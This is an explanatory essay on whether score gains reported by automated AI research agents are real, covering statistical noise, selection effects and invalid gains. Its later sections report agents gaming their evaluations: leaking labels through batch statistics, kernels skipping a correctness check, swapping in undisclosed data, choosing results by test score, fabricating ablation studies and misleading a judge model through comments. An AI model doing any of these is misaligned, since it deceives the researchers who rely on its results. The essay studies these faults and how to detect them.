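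A baseline that is already close to perfect limits the score an agent can earn, because the formula divides the improvement by the full range of the metric. One fairness task in *FML-bench* starts with a gap of 0.173 between two groups of people in how often a model gives them a favourable prediction. AI Scientist-v2 and OpenEvolve removed essentially the whole gap, which is the best any agent could do, and scored 0.173. On the unlearning task, where a statistical test compares the model with one that never saw the data, AI Scientist-v2 scored 0.944. That score corresponds to a p-value below one in a billion, so the test still showed a clear difference between the two models. Yet this partial success on unlearning counts more than five times as much in the average as closing the fairness gap.

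A normalised score doesn't measure how much a gain is worth in practice. If all mistakes are equally harmful, a raw gain of one point is worth as much at 50% accuracy as at 98%, because it prevents 10,000 mistakes in a million images in both cases. But if people will use a system without checking its work only when it errs less than 1.5% of the time, going from 98% to 99% is worth far more than going from 50% to 51%. For FR-Spec, the 13.4% gain in speed translates fairly directly into a smaller computing bill. The best pruning results are harder to value. One agent reduced perplexity to about 13 by adding two rounds of training, while the original method needs a single pass and no training. Someone who prunes one model and uses it for a year would probably accept the extra training, but someone who has to prune a hundred models by tomorrow might not.

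## Could the gain be chance?

A small gain may disappear when the baseline and the new method are run again, because both scores usually shift a little. The random seed affects the trained model, and the choice of test examples affects its measured score. A system that tries fifty versions will also tend to report a lucky one. Running more seeds averages out the variation from training, but it doesn't reduce the error from a small test set.

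### Luck in training and luck in the test set

Suppose a program's accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.3 percentage points. A single run will often be off by about 0.3 points. The average of $r$ runs has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of $\sigma/\sqrt r$, so nine runs reduce it to 0.1 points.

The test set adds an error of its own, because it is only a sample of the examples the program might meet. If the true accuracy is $p$ and the test set has $n$ examples, the standard error is

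$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The invented program that sorts animal photographs has an accuracy of 90% on 1,000 photographs, so the standard error of its score is 0.95 points. The agent's gain was 0.6 points, less than the standard error of either score. Training the program with a hundred seeds wouldn't reduce the standard error much, because every run would be tested on the same 1,000 photographs.

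The balance between these errors depends on the method. Of the three baseline methods that Jr. AI Scientist tried to improve, GL-MCM and Min-K%++ use pretrained models without further training, so most of their random error comes from the test examples. The third, LoCoOp, requires training, so its score also depends on which labelled images it gets and on randomness in the training run.

### A win without an improvement

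A search can produce a gain even if none of its edits does any good. Suppose an agent makes $k$ edits that leave the method exactly as good as before, and the system measures each version once and the baseline once. If each of these $k+1$ scores is equally likely to be the highest, the baseline comes out on top with probability $1/(k+1)$. Therefore

$$P(\text{at least one version beats the baseline})=1-\frac{1}{k+1}=\frac{k}{k+1}.$$

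This is 91% for ten edits and 98% for fifty, which is the limit on attempts in Jr. AI Scientist's main stage.

The result assumes that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the labels on any two of them would not change how likely the results are. It also assumes no ties. The amount of noise doesn't matter, because even tiny random differences put the scores in some order. The scores may be correlated, as they will be if every version is tested on the same images, as long as all pairs are correlated in the same way.

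Under these assumptions, the chance of no success in the first $j$ edits is $1/(j+1)$. If the system stops at its first success, half of all searches would end after one edit, and with a limit of fifty edits, the average search would take about 4.5.

Measuring the baseline more accurately makes a false win more likely. If many runs establish the baseline's true score, each useless edit has an even chance of scoring above it, and at least one of ten such edits will do so 99.9% of the time. A baseline measured only once sometimes scores high by luck, which makes it hard to beat. The accurate baseline is still better because it gives a better estimate of the size of the gain.

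These probabilities describe an extreme case, and Jr. AI Scientist's record suggests that its searches were different. Some of the ideas that Miyai and colleagues tested failed to beat the baseline. If edits made no difference and the system kept trying up to its limit, only one search in 51 would fail. Most edits were probably harmful, and a harmful edit needs more luck than a neutral one to beat the baseline. The 98% therefore shows a risk of the stopping rule, but it doesn't estimate how many of the system's gains are false. Miyai and colleagues acknowledge that the system may have found some of its successful solutions only by chance.

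The stopping rule also affects how large a false gain will look. Suppose the noise is normally distributed and independent across attempts, and the baseline's true score is known. If a system stops at the first edit that beats the baseline, a useless edit will seem to gain 0.8 standard deviations on average. If it makes all its attempts and then reports the best one, the average false gain is 1.54 standard deviations for ten useless edits and about 2.25 for fifty. With a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best of fifty useless edits would seem to gain almost 0.7 points on average.

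This upward bias, called the selection effect, applies to real improvements too. A version that is truly 0.5 points better may win the search with a measured gain of 0.9 because it was lucky. A rerun will probably show a smaller gain, even though the method works. AutoSOTA and ScientistTwo can keep searching after a first success, so they are more exposed to this exaggeration than a system that stops there.

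### Six thousandths of a point in two papers

A small gain can be hard to judge from published numbers, as two papers written by an earlier version of Jr. AI Scientist show. Miyai and colleagues submitted both, along with a third, to the Agents4Science conference and published the reviews.

One paper extends GL-MCM, which decides whether an image belongs to a known class. The original method compares each patch of the image with the class names and relies on the strongest match. The agent's version gives more weight to patches where the model is less uncertain. The paper reports two metrics:

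- AUROC is the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen image of an unknown class a higher "unknown" score than a randomly chosen image of a known class. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method 1.
- FPR95 is the share of unknown images that the method wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the known ones. Lower is better.

The agent's version raised AUROC from 0.9129 to 0.9188 and lowered FPR95 from 0.3495 to 0.2975. One reviewer wrote that the evaluation used 100 images per dataset, and another gave a range of 100 to 500. The paper had no error bars.

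Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, give a formula for the standard error of an AUROC $A$. With $n$ images of each kind it is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n-1)\left(\frac{A}{2-A}+\frac{2A^2}{1+A}-2A^2\right)}{n^2}}.$$

For $A=0.9129$ and $n=100$, this gives about 0.021. The reported gain is 0.0059, little more than a quarter of that.

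This is not a good reason to dismiss the gain, because the reported AUROC is apparently an average over several datasets, and averaging reduces the standard error. Averaging over four datasets with independent errors would halve it. The reduction is smaller if the datasets share the same known images, as they often do in this kind of test.

The comparison is also paired, since both methods presumably scored the same images. An unusually hard set of images lowers both AUROCs, and much of the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If the two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of the gain over $m$ independent datasets is

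$$\mathrm{SE}\times\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{m}}.$$

| Correlation between the two errors | Standard error of the gain, one dataset | Standard error of the gain, four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| 0.90 | 0.0095 | 0.0047 |
| 0.98 | 0.0042 | 0.0021 |

A gain of 0.0059 is less than half a standard error in the best case of the first row, but nearly three standard errors in the last cell. The scores of two versions of the same method could easily have a correlation anywhere between 0.90 and 0.98. The correlation can be calculated only from the scores of the individual images, not from the published averages.

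The number of images is also uncertain. If each of the four datasets had 100 unknown images, FPR95 would change in steps of 0.01, and its plain average over the datasets in steps of 0.0025. The baseline's 0.3495 isn't a multiple of 0.0025, which suggests that at least some datasets were larger. With 500 images of each kind, every standard error in the table would shrink by a factor of about 2.2.

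The improvement in FPR95 is larger, at 0.052, but this metric is also noisier. On a single dataset of 100 unknown images, an FPR95 of 0.35 has a standard error of nearly 0.05, even if the threshold is exactly right. The threshold depends on the few known images that the method scores as most like unknowns. With 100 known images, only about five fall on the wrong side of it, so different scores for one or two of them can change the FPR95.

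On one dataset, SUN, AUROC fell while FPR95 improved, although the paper claimed consistent improvements. The reviewers found the method sensitive to one of its settings, with no automatic way to choose it. If the agent chose that setting using the test images, the reported result is partly due to that selection. Even a gain of nearly three standard errors is weak evidence after dozens of attempts on the same images, because the best of fifty attempts with no real improvement is expected to show a gain of 2.25 standard errors by chance.

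The other paper extends LoCoOp. AUROC rose by 0.006 and FPR95 fell by 0.028, with gains on three of four datasets and a loss on SUN. These results came from a single seed. Since LoCoOp involves training, the test images are only one source of uncertainty, and a second run with different labelled examples might have reversed a gain this small.

Three AI reviewers independently score each submission from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the scale given in Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions*. The three papers' nine reviews averaged 3.1. In seven of the nine, the reviewer criticized missing error bars, single runs or the lack of statistical tests. One of those reviewers still gave the LoCoOp paper a 5 and called its evaluation "comprehensive and rigorous", so a reviewer may notice this problem and give it little weight.

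The gains are somewhat larger in the later papers, which Miyai and colleagues include with their own. The new extension of LoCoOp raises AUROC from 90.9% to 93.0% and lowers FPR95 from 42.0% to 31.5%. According to the paper, each experiment used three seeds, but it gives no spread between them. The paper also gives the number of labelled images per class as 16. Miyai and colleagues correct this to one in the margin and add that the experiments used only a subset of the data. With one labelled image per class, the result depends heavily on which image the method gets.

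The later extension of Min-K%++ tests two language models on texts of three lengths. AUROC improved in all six cases, by 0.6 to 1.6 points. If each case were independent and equally likely to improve or worsen, all six would improve by chance only once in 64 times. The consistency is therefore some evidence against chance, but it is weaker than that figure suggests, because results for the same model or similar texts tend to move together and the system chose this version for its good scores. On a second metric, the share of training texts found at a 5% false alarm rate, the new method did better in four cases, tied in one and did worse in one.

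### What it takes to rule out luck

For a method without training, a paired test can take very little work, because it uses results that already exist. The researcher counts the test examples that only the new method gets right and those that only the old one gets right. If the methods are equally good, each of these examples is equally likely to favor either method. In the animal example, the same gain of six photographs can come from very different counts.

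| Photographs newly right | Photographs newly wrong | Net gain | Chance of a difference this large if the methods are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 3% |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 18% |
| 56 | 50 | 6 | 63% |

The last column gives the p-value, which researchers commonly require to be below 5%. Only the first row meets that standard. A report that gives just the two accuracies, 90.0% and 90.6%, omits the information that distinguishes these cases.

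A paired test on one pair of trained models shows which model is better, but another training run might give a different answer. Comparing the methods requires training both again with seeds that were not used in the search. Retraining also removes the advantage of a lucky training run, since the winning version's score is measured again.

The number of runs depends on how the true gain $\delta$ compares with the standard deviation $\sigma$ between seeds. A common aim is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the gain, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. This takes about

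$$r\approx 2(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2\approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs for each method. If $\sigma$ is 0.3 points, a gain of 0.6 points needs four runs per method, a gain of 0.3 needs 16, and a gain of 0.1 needs 144. With very few runs the formula is somewhat optimistic, because the runs also have to provide the estimate of $\sigma$. The $\delta$ in the formula is the true gain, and a researcher who uses the inflated gain from a search will plan too few runs.

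Repeating runs takes a lot of time if training is slow. At twelve hours per run, 16 runs for each of two methods take 384 GPU hours, or 16 days on one GPU. An agent could use that time to test many more ideas. A sensible compromise is to search with single runs and repeat them only for the few versions that seem worth reporting.

Setting a minimum gain before the search begins also reduces false wins and takes no extra computing time, but the minimum has to be larger when the system makes more attempts. If the baseline's true score is known, the best of fifty useless edits will beat it by at least 2.25 standard deviations in nearly half of all searches. To reduce that share to 5%, the minimum gain has to be about 3.1 standard deviations. A strict minimum will also reject real improvements, because many useful improvements in machine learning are small.

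The remaining safeguard is a held-out test set that nobody uses until the search is over. The luck that helped the chosen version win then doesn't inflate its test score. However, splitting a dataset of a few hundred images this way may leave both parts too small to measure anything well. And if the result is disappointing and the agent goes back to work, the same data can't serve as a fresh test again.

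### One attempt per task

Repeated runs would be useful in AI4AI-Bench, because just over a third of the 290 attempts scored between 0.09 and 0.11, close to the baseline's 0.1. Chi and colleagues report one attempt for each configuration and task, with no error bars on the individual results. Yet they tell the agent in the Sokoban task not to "treat one training seed as a complete noise estimate" and to judge small improvements against the uncertainty.

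The perfect scores on that task are almost certainly not due to chance. But Kimi K3's model solves about 95 of the 512 puzzles, only eight more than the baseline. With only 512 puzzles, the standard error is about 8.5 puzzles, even before counting variation between training runs, so the gain could easily be luck.

The mathematics results are harder to interpret. The baseline answers 43.6% of the competition questions correctly, and the final test uses 32 answers to each of 60 questions. Five of the 25 attempts that produced a valid score beat the baseline, by 0.1 to 1.3 points. Random variation in the answers alone gives each score a standard error of up to 1.1 points, so all five gains could be due to chance.

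The twenty apparent losses on the same task are uncertain too. Every agent was compared with the same baseline score, so if that score was high by chance, all of them were at a disadvantage. The median attempt scored 42.9%, 0.7 points below the baseline. If the baseline had come out at that level, about half of the attempts would have matched or beaten it. Repeating the baseline run a few times would help and take little extra work, since one set of extra runs would serve all 29 configurations.

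The task of averaging image models involves no training, and the usual lead over the original code on this task, 80 images in 10,000, is more convincing. If the two models had been tested on separate sets of images, that lead would be only about 1.2 standard errors. Since they were tested on the same images, it would be two standard errors even if they disagreed on 1,600 of them, and they probably disagree on fewer because both are averaged from the same 72 ingredients. All 28 attempts that returned a model beat the baseline.

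Because AI4AI-Bench reruns the finished code from the start, a lucky training run during development doesn't carry over. A smaller selection effect remains because the final score is the best of up to three checkpoints. If the checkpoints' errors were independent, the best of three would be 0.85 standard deviations too high on average. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so the real bias is smaller, and it also affects the baseline. But how often checkpoints are saved depends on the code, and a version that saves only one doesn't have this bias.

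Repeating the final runs would still not show how reliable the agents are. An agent may try a different idea each time it starts, and its score depends heavily on that choice. Claude Opus 5's drop on Sokoban at its two highest effort levels may be an example. With one attempt at each level, nobody can tell whether more effort led it away from the good idea or it missed that idea twice by chance. The best configuration's mean of 0.288 is the highest of 29, so a repeat would probably score somewhat lower.

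Averages over many attempts are more reliable. Chi and colleagues report that the mean score rises by 0.102 from the lowest effort level to the highest, which is nearly four times the standard error of 0.027. The attempts are not fully independent, because they share ten tasks and ten baselines, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

*FML-bench* uses three runs per task, which give only a rough idea of the spread, and the two leading agents' means are too close to rank, at 0.001 apart. The benchmark's scale also turns some noise into apparent progress, because results below the baseline count as zero and unlucky runs can't cancel lucky ones. If those results are set to zero before averaging, an agent whose edits do nothing will still score about 0.4 standard deviations above zero on average.

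### When many attempts share one test set

Repeated scoring can make a test set unreliable even if no method trains on it. Suppose a test has 1,000 pictures, each of a cat or a dog, and someone submits 200 lists of random guesses. By luck, about half of the lists will score above 50%. If that person keeps only those lists and takes a majority vote for each picture, the combined list will score about 60%, because choosing lists by score uses information about the correct answers. On new pictures, it would still be right only half the time.

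In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an attack of this kind in public competitions that allow repeated submissions. Their remedy is for the leaderboard to show a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise to repeat the old score. This hides small differences due to luck, so entrants can't build on them. An automated search could use the same rule, but its agent would get no feedback on small real improvements.

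Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) offer a more general method in *The Reusable Holdout*. The procedure compares an analyst's result on the training data with the result on the held-out data. It returns the training value unless the two differ by more than a threshold, in which case it returns the held-out value with random noise added. The analyst therefore learns about the held-out data mainly when the training result was misleading, so the same data can support many more checks. In an experiment with random labels, repeated use of an ordinary held-out set made a worthless classifier look well above chance, but the new procedure did not. The protection depends on having enough data, so it would help little with a test of 100 images.

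Evidence from research done by humans is fairly reassuring. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had used for years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the models ranked in nearly the same order as before. If researchers had mostly fitted their models to the old test images, the newest models should have lost their lead. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy probably fell because the new images were a little harder.

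That finding concerns test sets of at least 10,000 images and models whose scores differ by many points. It is less reassuring when an agent checks a few hundred images after every edit and stops at a gain of half a point.

Studies of research agents find a gap between validation and test results. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo and colleagues (2025) ran agents on data-science competitions from the website Kaggle. The agents chose their final program by its validation score. Choosing it by its test score instead would have raised the share of competitions in which they won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. That increase overstates what better validation could achieve, because the best of many test scores is partly due to luck, but it does show that the agents often had a better program than the one they submitted.

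*AIRA_2*, the 2026 successor to one of those agents, attributes much of this apparent overfitting to noisy evaluation rather than to programs memorising the validation data. Longer searches keep helping when every candidate is scored with the same fixed evaluation and the agent can't see the data used for the final choice. If this is right, larger and more consistent validation sets would solve much of the problem without limiting search time.

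*FML-bench* records the absolute difference between the winning version's normalised gains on the validation and test data, so a test gain two points above the validation gain counts the same as one two points below it. The selection effect should usually make the validation gain larger, so the sign of the difference would be more informative than its size.

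## How can a higher score be an invalid gain?

A higher score is an invalid gain when it comes from breaking the conditions that make the score a measure of performance on the task. A new method can then clearly beat its baseline with every seed without being any better at the task. Repeating the run will often expose a gain that was only luck, but it will usually reproduce an invalid gain.

The conditions can break in four ways:

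- Information from the test data reaches the method, so the test no longer measures how the method handles new examples.
- The evaluator or the test procedure changes. For example, the new method may run on an easier part of the data, or a check on its answers may stop working.
- Someone picks a dataset or metric because the method looks good on it. The number is correct, but it doesn't support a general claim.
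- The paper reports experiments that nobody ran.

Many invalid gains are cases of reward hacking, which *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines as an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. The fault may lie in the scoring rule or in the environment, where a bug or a missing constraint lets an agent bypass the task. The agent need not intend to deceive, because an agent that has to raise a score keeps the edits that raise it, whether they improve the method or exploit a weakness in the measurement.

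### The batch error in GL-MCM

The batch error that Jr. AI Scientist repeatedly made with GL-MCM was one such edit. The usual test code loads the known images in batches, scores them and labels them 0. It then loads and scores the unknown images in the same way, but labels them 1. Finally, it computes the AUROC.

If a method scores each image separately, this grouping has no effect. The agent's code used statistics from the whole batch, and these carried information about the correct label.

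Miyai and colleagues do not give the agent's formula, but an invented one shows the effect. Suppose the scores of known images are normally distributed around 0 and those of unknown images around 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. With a distance $\Delta$ between the two averages and a standard deviation $\sigma$ within each group,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

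where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 0.76. Now replace each score $x_i$ by the average of itself and its batch's mean $\bar{x}$:

$$x_i'=\tfrac12 x_i+\tfrac12\bar{x}.$$

In a batch of 100 unknown images, the average score $\bar{x}$ is close to 1, so misleadingly low scores move up towards 1. In a batch of known images, misleadingly high scores move down towards 0. The two group averages stay 1 apart, but the standard deviation within each group falls to about 0.51, and the AUROC rises to 0.92.

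| How the images arrive | AUROC of the original scores | AUROC of the new scores |
|---|---|---|
| Batches of 100, all known or all unknown | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Batches of 100, half known and half unknown | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| One at a time | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The gain would disappear in use, where a detector has to work without anyone sorting the images first. Other batch statistics would lower the score even in the test. For instance, subtracting the batch mean from each final score would erase the difference between the groups and push the AUROC towards 0.5. A search for higher scores discards that version and keeps one in which the leaked label raises the score.

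The program runs without an error because averaging over a batch is an ordinary operation and the method still returns one score per image. It never reads the labels, and the evaluator is unchanged.

Someone who reads only the changed lines may see nothing odd, since normalising over batches is common in neural networks. A specialist spots the mistake by knowing that the test code loads the known and unknown images separately, and that a real detector doesn't receive them in separate groups. A simple test for the error is to shuffle the two groups together and score the images again. If each image's score depends only on that image, the AUROC should not change.

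Miyai and colleagues found this error during development, and their released papers do not contain it. They expect such errors to persist as coding agents improve, but they were working with Claude Sonnet 4, and a newer model may follow this particular convention. A sentence in the prompt could also prevent the error, but only after somebody has thought of the problem.

The same thing can happen in hardware. Dharna and colleagues retell a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary search had to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady rhythm. The winning circuit scored nearly perfectly by picking up radio waves from nearby computers, which looked steady enough during the two-millisecond measurement. It depended on the laboratory just as the agent's method depended on sorted batches.

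### A speed-up that skipped the check

In February 2025, Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes CUDA kernels, the small programs that run on Nvidia's GPUs. The company claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as common operations in PyTorch, the standard software for machine learning. The PyTorch version was the baseline, and the gain was its running time divided by the kernel's.

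A speed-up ratio is meaningful only if both programs compute the same result, because a program can save time by leaving out work. The evaluator therefore has to check the answers as well as the time. Outside users who tested Sakana's published kernels soon found that some of the speed-ups were false. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, and had also found other weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised, tightened the evaluation and said it would revise its paper.

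The fault was in the evaluator, so a better baseline would not have prevented this. People outside the company could find the fault because Sakana had released the kernels. They also had reason to look closely, because the reported speed-up was 100 times over widely used code. A false gain of 5% might have attracted no attention.

### Testing two systems for four faults

These cases were found by accident or through later checks. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) instead uses experiments designed to detect four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, leaking test data, misusing metrics, and selecting results by their test scores. The experiments tested AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, a system that takes a research project from literature review to finished paper. Both systems received scores to beat, but no baseline paper with code.

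A language model may have seen well-known datasets in training, so Luo and colleagues invented a task. Each example is a string of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether it is accepted or rejected. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth position.

To study how systems choose benchmarks, researchers made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them meaningless names, and asked each system to choose four. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list, whatever their difficulty, in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. AI Scientist-v2 spread its choices fairly evenly across difficulty levels when it saw only the names. When it also saw the best existing score on each dataset, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest of five levels, up from 18.0%.

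This preference would make a paper's accuracy look high, but it wouldn't necessarily make the baseline easier to beat, because the baseline scores were also highest on the easiest datasets. The datasets with the highest final scores may not be the ones with the largest gains.

To test for data leakage, they randomly flipped the labels of 20% or 30% of the test examples. A program that has learned the rule perfectly should score about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would suggest that it had used the test answers. AI Scientist-v2 exceeded this ceiling in five of 20 runs, and in four of those it reported scores between 97% and 100%.

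This happened because the system had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had generated itself, not because of leakage. The final paper sometimes failed to disclose the replacement. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and disclosed it in neither. One of those runs scored 66%, below the ceiling, so the trap alone would not have revealed the replacement. Luo and colleagues found it by examining the system's work.

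The metric experiment used two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to strings with many different shapes and the other to strings with many different colours. Luo and colleagues could worsen the score on either measure by flipping selected test labels. When the task description listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, even when it gave the worse score. When the colour measure came first, Agent Laboratory reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The order of the list explains this better than a preference for good results. AI Scientist-v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and substituted others, such as the F1 score.

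The clearest fault was in how the systems selected results. Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects, ranked so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores also had the best test score. They then reversed the test scores, left everything else unchanged, and let each system choose again.

| System | Test scores | Chose the best candidate by validation | Chose the worst candidate by validation |
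|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Original | 78.5% | 1.0% |
| Agent Laboratory | Reversed | 43.5% | 10.0% |
| AI Scientist-v2 | Original | 82.0% | 0% |
| AI Scientist-v2 | Reversed | 31.5% | 49.0% |

If the systems had ignored the test scores, reversing them would have made no difference. A careful researcher might also distrust a candidate that does well in validation and badly on the test. But acting on that suspicion turns the test set into a second validation set, so the final score then has to be measured on fresh data.

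Miyai and colleagues object that this study covers early systems without modern coding agents, which is a fair reason not to apply its percentages to systems from 2026. Newer agents may follow instructions about data and metrics more closely, but that would not remove the selection problem, because the system's design determines whether test scores are available when it chooses a result.

A baseline paper narrows the choice of datasets and metrics, but it doesn't prevent selection by test score. For example, when AutoSOTA worked on a method for forecasting share prices, Li and colleagues measured progress by the error on the test data, and the system dropped changes that failed to reduce that error. The error fell from 17.127 to 14.096. Selection probably doesn't explain all of such a large drop, but it makes the drop look somewhat larger than it is.

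The baseline also changed in this case. The 19% gain in the results table is correct relative to the published error of 17.411, but the gain was 17.7% relative to AutoSOTA's own re-run of the baseline.

### Experiments that exist only in the paper

An agent can also raise a paper's review score without improving any of its results. Jr. AI Scientist did this when it made up the ablation studies that AI reviewers had asked for.

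A paper's main comparison with the baseline may be sound, but an invented ablation study can lead other researchers to build on a component that does nothing.

Miyai and colleagues told the agent not to invent data or results, but it still tended to do so until they also gave it a structured summary of the real experiments, with the settings and outcome of each. This suggests that the agent fabricated evidence partly because it had too little real evidence to meet the request.

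The summaries reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The released extensions of LoCoOp and GL-MCM both describe additional experiments that never took place. Miyai and colleagues note that such fabrications tend to appear in the ablations and analysis rather than the main results, and that even human reviewers may miss them there.

Text can mislead an automated judge, as happened in a system called ACES. According to Dharna and colleagues, one language model in ACES wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required, with the aim of collecting a wide variety of puzzles. In one experiment, the first model began adding comments claiming that the puzzles required skills the code didn't need, and the second model copied those claims into its labels. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code. Reviewers of automated research can't ignore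 a paper's text, but they can check its claims against the result files, and Miyai and colleagues recommend building AI reviewers that do this.

### AutoSOTA's forbidden changes

Li and colleagues built seven rules against invalid gains into AutoSOTA:

1. Keep the settings of the metric fixed, and don't replace an average over runs with the best run.
2. Leave the evaluation script alone.
3. Take all predictions from the model itself, never from answers written into the code.
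4. Don't improve the target metric by making other reported metrics much worse.
5. Keep test data out of training, including fine-tuning and calibration.
6. Don't alter, filter, relabel or resample the data.
7. Identify and follow the conditions specific to each paper, such as how much history a forecasting method may see.

The system applies these rules at several points. The agent lists the paper's special conditions before it proposes anything, then checks each idea against the rules and rejects any that break one. It also checks any new idea it invents during the search, and the rules appear in the main prompt as absolute prohibitions.

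All of these safeguards rely on a language model judging its own plans. As Li and colleagues describe them, none examines the finished code, so a harmless idea can still become an invalid program. The GL-MCM batch error would be hard to catch because "normalise the scores" sounds acceptable, does not change the evaluator or the data, and uses real predictions. The fifth rule would catch it only if the agent recognised batch statistics as a form of calibration on test data, and the seventh only if the agent already knew that the test code sorts the images. No rule forbids choosing between versions by their test scores.

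The fourth rule is also open to interpretation. On the delivery-route task, AutoSOTA cut the gap to the best known routes from 0.914% to 0.444%, which counts as a 51.4% gain. It did this partly by solving 128 transformed versions of each problem instead of 8, and by adding classical methods for improving finished routes. The routes became about 0.5% shorter, while computing time rose about 28-fold, from about 3.7 to 103 seconds.

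Li and colleagues call this a deliberate trade-off, and a delivery company might accept it. But the result doesn't show that the new method is better when both programs run for the same time. A fair test would also give the original program 103 seconds.

Few figures exist for how often gains are invalid. AutoSOTA reports 20 failures among its 125 papers, but Li and colleagues leave unclear whether these were rule violations or simply runs without an improvement. If they were all violations, the rate would be 16%, which would probably be a minimum because some violations may have gone undetected.

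### Hidden evaluators, clean re-runs and readers

Some benchmarks, such as AI4AI-Bench, keep the evaluator where the agent can't reach it. This stops the agent from editing the evaluator or reading the answers from it, but it doesn't fix flaws in the evaluator. For example, if a hidden evaluator sends sorted batches to GL-MCM, a method that uses batch statistics will still benefit.

An evaluator can have a loophole even if earlier agents never found one. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent trained to find a character called the Oracle, deep in the dungeon of the computer game NetHack. The evaluator recorded success 40% of the time, far more than expected, but the agent was staying on the first level and eating a mould that causes hallucinations, which make monsters look like other characters. When a monster looked like the Oracle, the evaluator counted a success. Earlier algorithms had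 not found this loophole, and the researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored more effectively.

Re-running the finished code from a fresh copy can reveal that a main result was invented, or that a score depended on a file left over from an earlier run. But it will reproduce the batch error, because the error is part of the method. Re-running only the main experiment also won't detect an invented ablation study.

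Reading the code and logs can reveal more. Luo and colleagues measured how much it helps by having the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash look for the four faults they studied in research projects from the two systems. They prepared 200 projects for each fault, half of which had it, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Fault | Correct verdicts from the paper alone | Correct verdicts from the paper, logs and code |
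|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leaking test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misusing metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selecting results by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With only the paper, the model did no better than guessing. It did much better when it also had the logs and code, so Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require both for research by automated systems. However, the two systems rarely or never leaked data or misused metrics on their own, so the researchers inserted those faults by hand and altered the logs to match. Faults that arise naturally in a long search may be harder to find.

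At 74% accuracy, most of the model's warnings could also be wrong in ordinary use. With logs and code, the model found 78.3% of the faulty projects but flagged 30.0% of the sound ones. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 submitted papers contained a fault, the model would flag about 78 of them and 270 of the 900 sound papers, so fewer than one in four of its warnings would be right. The model could help an editor decide which papers to examine first, but not which to reject. A newer model might do considerably better.

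That leaves expert readers, who can recognise a problem that no rule covers. They have to know the baseline method and its usual test procedure, and their time is limited, so they can start with a targeted experiment. For a method like GL-MCM, they can mix the batches. For a faster kernel, they can compare its output with the original's on new inputs, and for an ablation study, they can run the experiment for one row of the table.

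## What produced the gain, and does it carry over?

A gain can be real and valid but have little to do with the idea in the paper. An agent that designs a new loss function (the quantity that training tries to minimise) will usually also change the learning rate, and it may let the program run longer. If the score rises, the paper will probably attribute the gain to the loss function. Anyone who wants to use that loss function elsewhere needs to know whether it caused the gain.

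Each possible cause has its own control experiment.

| Possible cause | Example | Control experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Longer training | Twice as many steps | Train the old method for as many steps |
| Better settings | A lower learning rate | Tune the old method with equal effort |
| More capacity | More trainable weights | Give the old method as many trainable weights |
| New data | Generated examples | Train the old method on the same data |
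| New learning rule | A different loss function | Change only the rule and leave the rest alone |

A better setting mostly helps people who run the same code on similar data, whereas a better learning rule might help anyone who trains that kind of model.

### What the agents changed in AI4AI-Bench

Chi and colleagues designed AI4AI-Bench partly to tell these causes apart. They had a language model sort the edits in each submission into eight families. Four concern how the run goes: the length of training and how often the program saves, the settings, the choice of checkpoint, and the amount of trainable capacity. The other four concern how the model learns: the loss, the supervision (the signal that indicates which outputs are right), the update rule, and the training data.

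The analysis leaves out Kimi K3 and covers 280 submissions, 17 of which contained no change that the language model could classify. Of the other 263, 141 changed only how the run goes, and 122 changed how the model learns. On the benchmark's scale, where the original code scores 0.1, submissions that changed how the model learns averaged 0.226 and the rest averaged 0.126. The gap is more than four times its standard error. Part of it comes from the Sokoban task, without which the averages are 0.182 and 0.128.

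Chi and colleagues point out that the comparison isn't randomised. Stronger systems more often changed how the model learns, and they might have scored higher anyway, so these figures don't show that such a change adds 0.1 to a score.

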